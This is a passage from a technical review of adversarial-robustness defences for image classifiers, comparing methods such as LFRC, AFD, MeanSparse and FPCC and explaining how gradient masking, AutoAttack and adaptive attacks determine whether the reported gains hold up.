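and training adds 100 times this amount to the cross-entropy on attacked pictures. In the main experiments, it applies only to the last block of the network.

Matching the relations between pictures constrains a network less than matching each picture's own features. In a layer with two channels, a dog picture might have the features (1, 0) and a cat picture (0, 1). If an attack swaps these features, each picture has the features of the other class. The similarity between the two pictures' features is still 0, so the LFRC loss stays at its minimum. A penalty on changes to each picture's own features would increase. In LFRC, only the cross-entropy on attacked pictures discourages the swap.

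Cosine similarity also treats features differently from the z-score of Hu and colleagues. The latent features (2, 1, 0, 1) and (7, 6, 5, 6) have the same pattern, but their cosine similarity is only 0.88, because adding 5 to every channel changes the vector's direction.

LFRC raised the AutoAttack accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 46.77% to 47.55%, and that of a TRADES network from 48.30% to 49.39%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points for the first network and rose by 0.6 for the second. Liu and colleagues chose these checkpoints by their accuracy on attacked test images, which probably makes all four AutoAttack figures slightly too high. LFRC improved every AutoAttack result for ResNet-18, by 0.5 to 1.7 points, across two datasets, three kinds of adversarial training and two stopping points.

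That consistency is the best evidence for LFRC, because a single comparison can easily mislead at this scale. When Liu and colleagues replaced the exponential in the loss with the absolute difference, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.63%, slightly below adversarial training alone. But for small differences $e^{|d|}$ is almost the same as $1 + |d|$, so the two losses should train the network in nearly the same way. The 0.9-point gap in their accuracy may come largely from chance differences between training runs.

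The choice of layer also mattered. LFRC applied after the first, second or third block of the ResNet-18 gave 45.91%, 46.52% and 46.36% respectively, all below the 46.77% of plain adversarial training. Keeping relations stable in earlier layers therefore did not help, at least when the penalty applied to one block at a time.

Liu and colleagues also combined LFRC with standard training and measured 50.12% accuracy under PGD, about the same as adversarial training. If this held under stronger attacks, matching relations could largely replace training on labelled attacked pictures. However, they give no AutoAttack figure for this network, and ALP's reported robustness did not hold under stronger attacks.

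### Shifts in a common direction

ALP penalises how far an attack moves a picture's logits. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Robust Generalization with Shift Consistency Regularization*, examine whether an attack moves the features of same-class pictures in the same direction. They define the shift as $s(x) = h(x') - h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the last hidden features of a picture $x$ and $x'$ is the attacked picture. They argue that attacks shift pictures of one class in diverse directions, so attacked test pictures end up with different features from attacked training pictures, and what the network learned from training no longer applies to them.

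Their theorem concerns the robust generalisation gap $G_{\text{adv}}$, the difference between the average loss on attacked training pictures and the expected loss on new attacked pictures. With $G$ for the same gap on clean pictures, the published bound is

$$G_{\text{adv}} \le G + \frac{k}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j \in N_c}\|s(x_j) - \bar{s}_c\|_2^2 + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

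Here $n$ is the number of training pictures, $K$ is the number of classes, $N_c$ is the set of training pictures in class $c$, and $\bar{s}_c$ is the expected shift of that class. The constant $k$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For CIFAR-10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about $0.02M$.

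The middle term is the shift inconsistency. If an attack moves one dog picture by (0.3, 0) and another by (−0.3, 0), and the expected shift is zero, each picture adds 0.09 to the sum. If the attack moves every dog picture by (0.3, 0), the expected shift is also (0.3, 0), so the sum is zero.

A network can have a small gap and still not be robust. If an attack moved the features of every dog picture by exactly the same amount and made the network classify them all as cats, shift inconsistency would be zero, but the network would fail on both training and test pictures. The penalty makes sense only together with adversarial training, which keeps the loss on attacked training pictures low.

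The square in the middle term is also puzzling, because a limit on how fast the loss changes would normally involve the distance itself. Halving all features and doubling the last layer's weights changes no predictions, but it doubles $k$ and quarters the squared distances, which halves the middle term. The size of the term therefore means little by itself, though the general idea that scattered shifts make attacked test pictures harder to predict does not depend on the square.

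Zhang and colleagues tracked a CIFAR-10 network during feature scattering, a form of adversarial training that moves the features of a whole batch away from the clean ones. From epoch 60 to 190, shift inconsistency and the extra accuracy gap on attacked images changed together under PGD and C&W attacks. Overfitting could cause both, so this does not show that inconsistent shifts cause the gap. Their penalty pushes each class's shifts towards a common direction, and they report that it improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

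### Separating out the features behind wrong predictions

Adversarial fine-tuning saves time by giving a normally trained network only a few epochs of adversarial training. In the 2025 conference paper *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found that the distance between clean and attacked features in the last hidden layer tended to grow during fine-tuning with three adversarial fine-tuning methods. They attribute this to "confused" features, which the attack disturbs and which lead to wrong predictions.

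Their method, Adversarial Fine-tuning via Disentanglement (AFD), passes the attacked picture's last hidden features $h(x')$ through two linear layers, giving $f_1 = A_1 h(x')$ and $f_2 = A_2 h(x')$. The first is meant to hold the features that identify the object, and the second the confused ones. With the recommended weights, the total loss is

$$0.05\,\ell(Wf_2, y') - 0.25\,D(f_1, f_2) + \ell(Wf_1, y) + 25\,D(f_1, h_0(x)),$$

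where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $W$ is the last layer's weights, $D$ is one minus the cosine similarity, and $h_0$ is a frozen copy of the normally trained network.

For an attacked dog picture, training works as follows:

1. AFD finds the wrong class $y'$ that gets the highest logit from $f_1$, for example "cat".
2. It trains $A_2$ alone to make $f_2$ predict "cat", so that $f_2$ captures what points to the wrong answer.
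3. It holds $f_2$ fixed and trains the rest of the network to turn $f_1$ away from it.
4. It trains $f_1$ to predict "dog" and to point in the same direction as the features that the normally trained network gives to the clean picture.

After training, AFD discards $A_2$ and multiplies $A_1$ into the last layer. The finished network has no extra modules, such as the auxiliary classifiers in CAS and CIFS, so an ordinary attack has access to all of it.

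On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning of a ResNet-18 gave 45.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. The separation step alone raised this to 46.88%, alignment alone to 46.81%, and the two together to 47.40%. Stronger alignment raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under PGD. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a normally trained network relies partly on non-robust features. Copying its features too closely would then bring some of the non-robust ones back.

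Whether AFD isolates the features that cause errors is less certain. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the supposedly confused features, $f_2$, predict the right class 39% of the time, compared with 85% for $f_1$. On CIFAR-100, $f_2$ does almost as well as $f_1$, at 58% compared with 66%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a linear layer has trouble separating so many classes in such small images.

The feature gap is also a poor guide to robustness. It was 0.212 for AFD, 0.236 for plain fine-tuning and 0.453 for a method called ARREST. Yet ARREST did slightly better than plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, with 46.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, but worse on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The gap is a raw distance, so it also grows when a network produces larger features.

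### Flattening small variations after training

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, leave the weights of an adversarially trained network alone and insert an operation before each activation function, the step that in many networks sets negative values to zero. For every channel, they compute the mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ over the training set. The operation replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself:

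$$a \mapsto \begin{cases} \mu_d & \text{if } |a - \mu_d| \le \alpha\sigma_d, \\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and $\alpha$ is 0.25. MeanSparse then replaces every value between 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.5. An attack that moves a value from 0.45 to 0.58 has no effect, but one that moves a value from 0.58 to 0.62 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.62, which is three times the change without MeanSparse. MeanSparse therefore helps only if attacks depend more on changes inside the band than on crossing its edge.

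Unlike the other methods, MeanSparse does not compare an attacked picture with its clean version. It assumes that feature values near the mean carry little information about a picture but can still be exploited by an attacker. In the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time, clean accuracy fell only from 93.68% to 93.63%, which supports the first part of that assumption. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. Leading networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet gained slightly more under AutoAttack, rising 2.1 points to 44.78% and 2.6 points to 62.12% respectively.

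Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, because the gradient is zero inside the band. In one of their two checks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30% with $\alpha = 0.2$. However, Square Attack is much weaker than gradient attacks on this network, and the flat band also keeps it from detecting small improvements to its perturbation.

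The second check is an adaptive attack that avoids changing values inside the bands. It left the network with 53.56% accuracy, compared with 51.56% for the original under PGD. But Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting attack in AutoAttack, reduced the same protected network to 50.37% without being adapted to the defense, so the adaptive attack was not strong. An attacker could instead compute gradients as if the operation were absent, or attack the original network and use the resulting images against the protected one. The ablation experiments include neither attack, so part of the gain may come from masking.

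In a normally trained ResNet-18, MeanSparse raised accuracy under attack from 49.09% to 52.06% at a budget of 1/255, but accuracy stayed at zero at 8/255. Suppressing small deviations is therefore not enough to protect a network if an attacker can still control the larger ones.

### How large are the gains?

The table compares each method with adversarial training of the same network on CIFAR-10. All budgets are 8/255 except in the first two rows, where they are 16/255:

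| Attack | Network | Method | Without | With | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest PGD | ResNet-20, mixed batches | ALP | 7.3% | 10.5% | +3.2 |
| Strongest PGD | ResNet-20, attacked pictures only | ALP | 6.7% | 6.4% | −0.3 |
| Auto-PGD | ResNet-18 | MeanSparse | 49.12% | 50.37% | +1.25 |
| AutoAttack | ResNet-18, best checkpoint | ALP | 46.77% | 47.42% | +0.65 |
| AutoAttack | ResNet-18, best checkpoint | LFRC | 46.77% | 47.55% | +0.78 |
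| AutoAttack | ResNet-18, last epoch | AFD | 43.68% | 47.40% | +3.72 |
| AutoAttack | WRN-28-10, best checkpoint | ALP | 48.87% | 48.17% | −0.70 |
| AutoAttack | WRN-28-10, best checkpoint | LFRC | 48.87% | 49.46% | +0.59 |
| AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, last epoch | AFD | 45.81% | 51.62% | +5.81 |
| AutoAttack | WRN-94-16 | MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | +1.57 |

AFD has by far the largest gains, but its baseline is unusually weak because plain adversarial training loses robustness late in training. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 44.11% accuracy at the last epoch and 46.77% at its best checkpoint, so stopping early would give most of AFD's gain on that network. TRADES, which uses none of AFD's steps, reached 48.52% on the same network. On the wider WRN-34-10, AFD beat TRADES by 2.4 points, which is harder to explain by the choice of epoch. Including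 the normal training that comes first, AFD takes about a third as long as full adversarial training on a ResNet-18.

Other additions to adversarial training help as much without matching any features. Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to withstand small changes to its weights, raised the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 under AutoAttack from 46.77% to 49.12%, three times the gain from LFRC. Adding LFRC as well raised it to 50.18%. Matching relations therefore contributes something that weight perturbation does not, but it might still work by reducing overfitting in general. Testing this would require comparing LFRC with an equally strong penalty that does not use the attacked images.

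## How are gains from clean-image constraints tested, and which have survived?

Adversarial training attacks every picture as the network learns, so a network with no resistance to that attack does badly during training. Training with a clean-image constraint includes no attacked pictures, so the only evidence of robustness comes from attacks that researchers run afterwards. If those attacks are weak, a useless constraint can look like a strong defence. The released model for adversarial logit pairing similarly looked robust until researchers ran PGD for longer.

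### How an attack can miss adversarial examples

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails when that gradient is missing, noisy or misleading. Athalye and colleagues trace these failures to three features of a defence's design. The defence may include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or numerically unstable arithmetic. It may use randomness, which makes the gradient differ from run to run. Its computation may also be so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes before it reaches the pixels. Training can also produce misleading gradients by accident.

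A misleading gradient is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose an attacker can shift a picture of a dog along a single direction by an amount $t$ between −8 and 8, and the margin (the logit for "dog" minus the largest other logit) is

$$m(t) = 0.8 - 0.15\,t + 0.3\sin(\pi t).$$

The margin falls to −0.4 at $t = 8$, so an adversarial example exists. But the sine term makes the slope +0.79 at $t = 0$, so an attack that follows the slope downhill moves toward negative $t$, away from that example. With a step size of 2, PGD stops at −2, −4, −6 and −8, and the slope is the same at each stop. The attack ends with a margin of 2, which favors "dog" more strongly than the starting margin did. If the attack starts at $t = 1$ instead, the slope is −1.09, and PGD moves to 3, 5 and 7. At 7, the margin is −0.25 and the label is wrong.

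Athalye and colleagues developed a remedy for each kind of failure. If a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, for example, most tiny changes to the picture don't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can round as usual when running the network forward, but compute the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong but still useful. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Against a defence that uses a very long computation, a change of variables can remove the part that makes the gradient vanish or explode.

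*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested new attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

### The usual checks

Some results are impossible if an attack works properly, so they are signs of gradient masking. Besides one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, Athalye and colleagues list three:

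- An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some pictures correctly classified.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.
- Random changes within the budget find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

The ripple example shows some of these signs but not others. From $t = 0$, FGSM jumps straight to −8 and fails, as PGD does, so comparing the two reveals nothing. Raising the budget sends both attacks further in the wrong direction, which is a clear warning. Another warning is that random values of $t$ succeed about one time in six. More steps of the same size wouldn't help, but a few random restarts would.

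*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence, built from several networks, whose original paper misread the budget check. That paper took the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can get more than 10% of ten equally common classes right. The original attack had failed because of an unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code. Tramèr and colleagues removed it, used a loss based on logits and targeted each wrong class from several starting points. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 then fell below 5%, compared with the 57% originally reported.

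Using too few attack steps can have the same effect. Another defence trained several networks to differ in their wrong answers. The original evaluation used only ten steps of PGD and reported 30.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, slightly more than an adversarially trained network had at that budget. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attack had stopped too early, and Croce and Hein later measured an accuracy of 0.00%.

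A defence that fails one of these checks has not been tested properly, but passing them all doesn't show that it is robust. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case of masking. An attack can improve steadily with more steps and a larger budget and still be much weaker than one nobody tried.

### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack leaves a researcher fewer choices to get wrong. It consists of these four attacks:

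1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss runs for 100 steps and tries to cause any wrong label.
2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), targets nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a wrong class, again for nine classes.
4. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

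Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks at set points (after 22, 41 and 57 steps, and so on) whether to halve it. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image found so far. This lets the attack search the whole permitted range with large steps before refining the result with small ones.

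The second loss deals with networks that have very large logits. Let $m$ be the margin of the true class over the largest other logit, $a$ the largest of all the logits and $b$ the third-largest. The untargeted version is then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{-m}{a - b}.$$

For a dog picture with logits of 3 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for the rest, the DLR loss is −1/3. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 flattens the cross-entropy loss but leaves the DLR loss at −1/3, so the attack still has a gradient to follow.

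AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, so the combined accuracy can be far below what any single attack leaves. For example, two attacks that each fool a different half of the pictures leave 50% accuracy separately and 0% together. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. They note that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* had overestimated their defences.

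AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. One of the 49 networks kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, which makes its output change abruptly and its gradients useless. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, but Square Attack alone, with twice the queries and ten restarts, reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures.

### Designing an attack on a pattern constraint

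A fixed set of attacks contains nothing aimed at internal features. To test a constraint on feature patterns, an attacker can add the patterns to the objective. Let $p_l(x')$ be the attacked picture's feature pattern at layer $l$, and $d_{t,l}$ the class pattern of a wrong class $t$. The attacker then looks for

$$\max_{x'}\; L(x', y) - c\sum_l \|p_l(x') - d_{t,l}\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

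The first term raises the loss for the true label. The second pulls the patterns towards those of class $t$, and can still give the attacker a direction to follow when the cross-entropy is flat. The attacker repeats the search for every wrong class, with several values of $c$ and several random starts, and the image counts as robust only if every attempt fails.

The test is better if the attack aims towards another class instead of just pushing the pattern away from the true one. Distance from the true class pattern is a poor measure of success, because a large change in a channel that later layers ignore increases the distance without affecting the label. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found that several published tests had used losses without this property.

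Matching a class pattern does not guarantee the wrong label either, because the pattern leaves out the mean and scale of the features. A variant of the attack therefore uses the method of Sabour and colleagues, which alters a picture so that its full activations match those of a real picture from another class. Tramèr and colleagues used this method against a CIFAR-10 defence that combined a classifier with a detector of unusual inputs, and it fooled both at once every time.

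Evaluations should test a range of values for the constant $c$, including zero and very large values. The experiments with CAS, CIFS and EWAS showed that the weight on an auxiliary target can determine whether a defence looks strong or useless. But Tramèr and colleagues advise against extra terms unless they are necessary, since a simpler objective is easier to optimise and its failures are easier to diagnose.

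"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" tested 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though almost all had already faced some kind of adaptive attack in their original papers. No single attack strategy would have worked on all 13. The defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how many published defences are weak. The paper also leaves open the possibility that some of the underlying techniques help a little.

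### Separating the classes in hidden layers

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a constraint that closely resembles the one of Hu and colleagues. Each class has a learned centre $w_k$ at several depths of the network, and training pulls the features $f_i$ of a picture towards the centre of its own class and away from the others. With $K$ classes, the loss is

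$$L_{PC} = \sum_i \Big\{\|f_i - w_{y_i}\|_2 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}\big(\|f_i - w_j\|_2 + \|w_{y_i} - w_j\|_2\big)\Big\}.$$

Training adds this term to the cross-entropy at each chosen depth. The reasoning is that if an attack can move a picture's features by at most $\lambda$, and the features of pictures from different classes are always more than $2\lambda$ apart, then no attack can move a picture's features into another class's region.

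The loss increases the distance between classes without limiting $\lambda$. Suppose every picture sits on its class centre and all centres are a distance $D$ apart. Each picture then contributes $-2D$ to the loss. Doubling all features and centres lowers this to $-4D$, but it also doubles how far an attack can move the features, so the network is no safer. The z-score in the method of Hu and colleagues prevents the loss from being lowered this way, because doubling the features leaves the pattern unchanged, but it doesn't limit how far an attack can move the pattern.

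Mustafa and colleagues claimed 46.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.03, and said their experiments ruled out obfuscated gradients. Croce and Hein tested a released ResNet-110 and measured 0.28% robust accuracy, compared with the published 32.32% they list for it. The 46.7% probably comes from another version or setting.

Croce and Hein do not say whether the network they tested was adversarially trained, and its low result is not enough to tell. The defence based on disagreeing networks, for example, fell to 1.02% in what appears to be its adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding a defence to adversarial training often gives less robustness than adversarial training alone, because a defence that makes adversarial examples hard for a tester to find also makes them hard for the training attack to find.

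### Fixed centres

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fix the class centres before training and place them as far apart as possible. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss replaces the cross-entropy entirely:

$$L_{MMC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f - \mu_y\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ is the picture's last features and $\mu_y$ is the fixed centre of its class. The network assigns each picture to the class with the nearest centre. Since the centres cannot move, the network can't lower the loss by spreading everything out. Pang and colleagues argue that cross-entropy scatters the features thinly, and that packing them densely around fixed points makes better use of the training data. They reported much better robustness, including under attacks that they had adapted to the defence.

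Those attacks did not account for severely vanishing gradients. The defence computes its logits from the distances to the centres, and Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Softmax then gives the other classes probabilities of about $10^{-87}$, too small for the number format that networks normally use. The probability of the true class rounds to 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is exactly zero.

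Dividing the logits by a constant, the usual fix, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the cross-entropy and minimised the squared distance $\|f(x') - \mu_t\|_2^2$ to each wrong centre in turn, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. This distance is the second term of the pattern attack above, used alone and at a single layer. They say the original paper did not analyse adaptive attacks, which contradicts the paper's own description. The two papers may define "adaptive" differently.

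Croce and Hein tested the defence both with and without adversarial training. The version with the lower clean accuracy (80.89%, against 93.52%) is presumably the adversarially trained one. These are the accuracies that each attack left on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% | 32.32% |
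| Pang and colleagues, clean training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Pang and colleagues, adversarial training | 57.07% | 43.50% | 44.06% | 49.73% | 43.48% | 55.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |

For the clean-trained network with fixed centres, changing the loss that the attack follows lowers accuracy from 89.48% to zero. The standard checks would have caught this, because Square Attack does much better than the white-box attack on the cross-entropy. On the network of Mustafa and colleagues, the white-box attacks beat Square Attack, as they should, so the same checks would have missed the problem, and only a stronger white-box attack showed how weak the network was.

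When fixed centres are combined with adversarial training, accuracy is 43.48%, about the same as with plain adversarial training in the last row. The apparent eight-point lead in the published figures disappears, although the networks differ in design, so the fixed centres could still help or hurt slightly.

### Widening the gap between probabilities

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, observe that attacked pictures usually end up in the most probable wrong class. They therefore replace the cross-entropy with a loss that widens the gap between the probability of the true class and those of the wrong classes, and add a constraint on the logits to keep small changes to the picture from closing that gap.

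The second part is essential because a probability gap alone is weak evidence of robustness. With logits of 3 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes, the gap between "dog" and "cat" is 0.36. Multiplying all logits by 10 widens the gap to almost 1. The same pixel changes still switch the prediction from "dog" to "cat", but they are harder for PGD to find.

Li and colleagues report that the loss works against white-box and black-box attacks on several datasets. The re-evaluations by Croce and Hein and by Tramèr and colleagues don't cover it, because they predate the paper, which appeared in December 2020. Any test of the loss should at least include an attack whose own loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, since both earlier defences had looked far stronger than they were.

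### A method that survived better

A 2019 method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept most of its published accuracy under attack in Croce and Hein's comparison, which is a reason not to dismiss clean training altogether. The method penalises the curvature of the loss around each picture and does not train on the output of an attack such as PGD. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of its wide residual network from the published 41.4% to 38.50%, and that of its ResNet-18 from 36.3% to 33.70%.

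Most of the claimed robustness is therefore real, though still below that of plain adversarial training. But the method is a poor precedent for pattern constraints, because it acts directly on how the loss changes near an image, while a pattern constraint acts on the image's features. Its penalty is also computed along the direction of an FGSM step, so the method uses part of an attack.

### DeepDefense

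Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, constrain the relation between a layer's features and the gradient of the loss at that layer. If $F_i$ is the list of activations in layer $i$, training minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \beta_i\left(1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_{F_i} L_{\text{task}},\, F_i\rangle}{\|\nabla_{F_i} L_{\text{task}}\|\,\|F_i\|}\right),$$

where $\beta_i$ sets the strength of the constraint. The fraction is the cosine between the gradient and the features, so the penalty disappears when they point in the same direction.

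Suppose a layer has the features (3, 4) and the gradient (0.6, 0.8), which are perfectly aligned. A change of (0.4, −0.3) is perpendicular to both. Its dot product with the gradient is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so to a first approximation the loss doesn't change. Only changes along the features, which scale them all up or down together, still affect the loss. DeepDefense is meant to make the loss insensitive to changes in the feature pattern, rather than to keep the pattern fixed. The loss remains sensitive to the features' overall scale, which is not part of the pattern.

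The alignment is much weaker on new pictures. In the network constrained on three layers, the cosine was around 0.93 on training pictures but only 0.52 to 0.54 on test pictures. At 0.53, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the features is about 85% as long as the whole gradient.

Lin and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using only test pictures that all the compared networks had classified correctly. The accuracies are therefore not comparable with those from AutoAttack on the full test set. Their paper doesn't state the budget for the main table, from which these averages over five training runs come:

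| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.42% | 53.17% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| Auto-PGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

DeepDefense beats adversarial training by 50 points under PGD but trails it by almost nine under targeted Auto-PGD. This is probably because its penalty shapes the gradient of the training loss, which is close to the gradient that ordinary PGD follows. An attack that uses differences between logits follows a different gradient and does much better. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also does better than PGD, and this is a standard sign of gradient masking.

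The last row can't be an accurate measure of robustness. AutoAttack includes targeted Auto-PGD, which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero, so AutoAttack must do the same at the same budget. Either the run failed or it used a far smaller budget. The budgets may well differ between attacks, since Auto-PGD left the adversarially trained network with much higher accuracy than PGD did. This possibility also weakens the comparison between PGD and Square Attack, but not the comparisons within a row.

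Lin and colleagues describe no attack designed against the alignment, and they concede that such methods probably offer little protection against gradient-free attacks. Until someone repeats the tests with a working AutoAttack at a stated budget, the figure to use is the 19.35% under targeted Auto-PGD, which is lower than the adversarially trained network's.

### Automating the re-tests

Researchers publish defences faster than specialists can attack them, so automating the attacks would help. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could do this. An agent, meaning a language model that can write and run code, receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must produce attacked versions of the images within a fixed budget. It succeeds if the defended classifier's accuracy on the attacked images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

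To assemble the test, the researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code, but they could get only 46 to run after a few hours of effort on each. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. Independently testing a large share of published defences would therefore require rebuilding them first.

The 46 papers provided 51 implementations. The researchers added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent worked in four stages, and the best model on the real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

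| Stage | Implementations completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful PGD attack | 11 |

That is a success rate of 21%. The slightly older Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against 18 of the 24 course exercises, or 75%. The difference suggests that much of the difficulty comes from untidy research code. But the agents never found a fix when PGD ran and the gradients were misleading, which is when a re-test matters most.

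These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the 21% doesn't indicate what an agent could do in late 2026. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't conclusively break the defence, because they may have run the defence with poor settings or in simplified form. A failed attack is even weaker evidence that a defence works.

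### How robust are the best networks?

According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard then covered more than 120 models and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate of its robust accuracy. The estimate matters when another attack has lowered a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did.

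The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 kept 59.53% accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255. By 2024, the leading network on RobustBench had reached 73.71%, and Amini and colleagues raised this to 75.28% by adding MeanSparse. All three results rely on adversarial training. MeanSparse masks gradients, so 73.71% is the more reliable of the two later figures. Higher figures may have appeared since.

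## How does the Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint train a network?

Like the methods of Mustafa and colleagues and Pang and colleagues, the Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint (FPCC) pulls the features of unattacked images towards a reference for their class. Hu and colleagues also disturb those features at random during training. Spatial-wise Feature Modification (SFM) adds noise to the image, and Channel-wise Feature Selection (CFS) removes some of a layer's channels. Pattern-based Robustness Optimization (PRO) then penalises the network if the disturbed features depart from the pattern of the true class.

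According to the feature-pattern hypothesis, an attack adds interfering features and weakens critical ones. The disturbances imitate the first effect with noise and the second with missing channels. Hu and colleagues reason that a network that keeps the right pattern despite both should also keep it under attacks it was not trained on.

### One training step

SFM comes first. It adds a random amount to every pixel value of the image $x$:

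$$x^{\text{aug}} = x + \delta, \qquad \delta \in (-\epsilon, +\epsilon).$$

The paper doesn't name the distribution, but the formula suggests an independent, uniform draw for each value.

The network processes the noisy image as usual until it reaches a layer with CFS. There, CFS multiplies each channel by a random 0 or 1. If $u$ is the latent feature of that layer, the result is

$$\tilde{u}_d = b_d\,u_d, \qquad b_d \in \{0, 1\}.$$

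The formula describes channel averages, but the next convolution needs complete grids, so CFS presumably sets a removed channel to zero at every position.

The remaining channels pass through a few more layers to a layer $l$ with PRO. PRO averages that layer's channels over their positions, applies the z-score to get the feature pattern $p^{(l)}$, and measures its L1 distance from the class pattern of the true class:

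$$L_{PT}^{(l)} = \|p^{(l)} - d_y^{(l)}\|_1.$$

CFS and PRO come in pairs, and a network can have several pairs at different depths. For a batch of $M$ images and a set $N$ of layers with PRO, the total loss is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(L_{CE,i} + \lambda\,\big[\text{sum of } L_{PT,i}^{(l)} \text{ over all } l \text{ in } N\big]\Big),$$

where $L_{CE,i}$ is the cross-entropy for image $i$, $L_{PT,i}^{(l)}$ is its pattern distance at layer $l$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the patterns count.

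Gradient descent then updates the network's weights and the class patterns together. The printed algorithm takes gradients with respect to $x_i$, the paper's symbol for an image. This is probably an error, because updating the weights requires gradients with respect to the weights.

### Four channels through CFS and PRO

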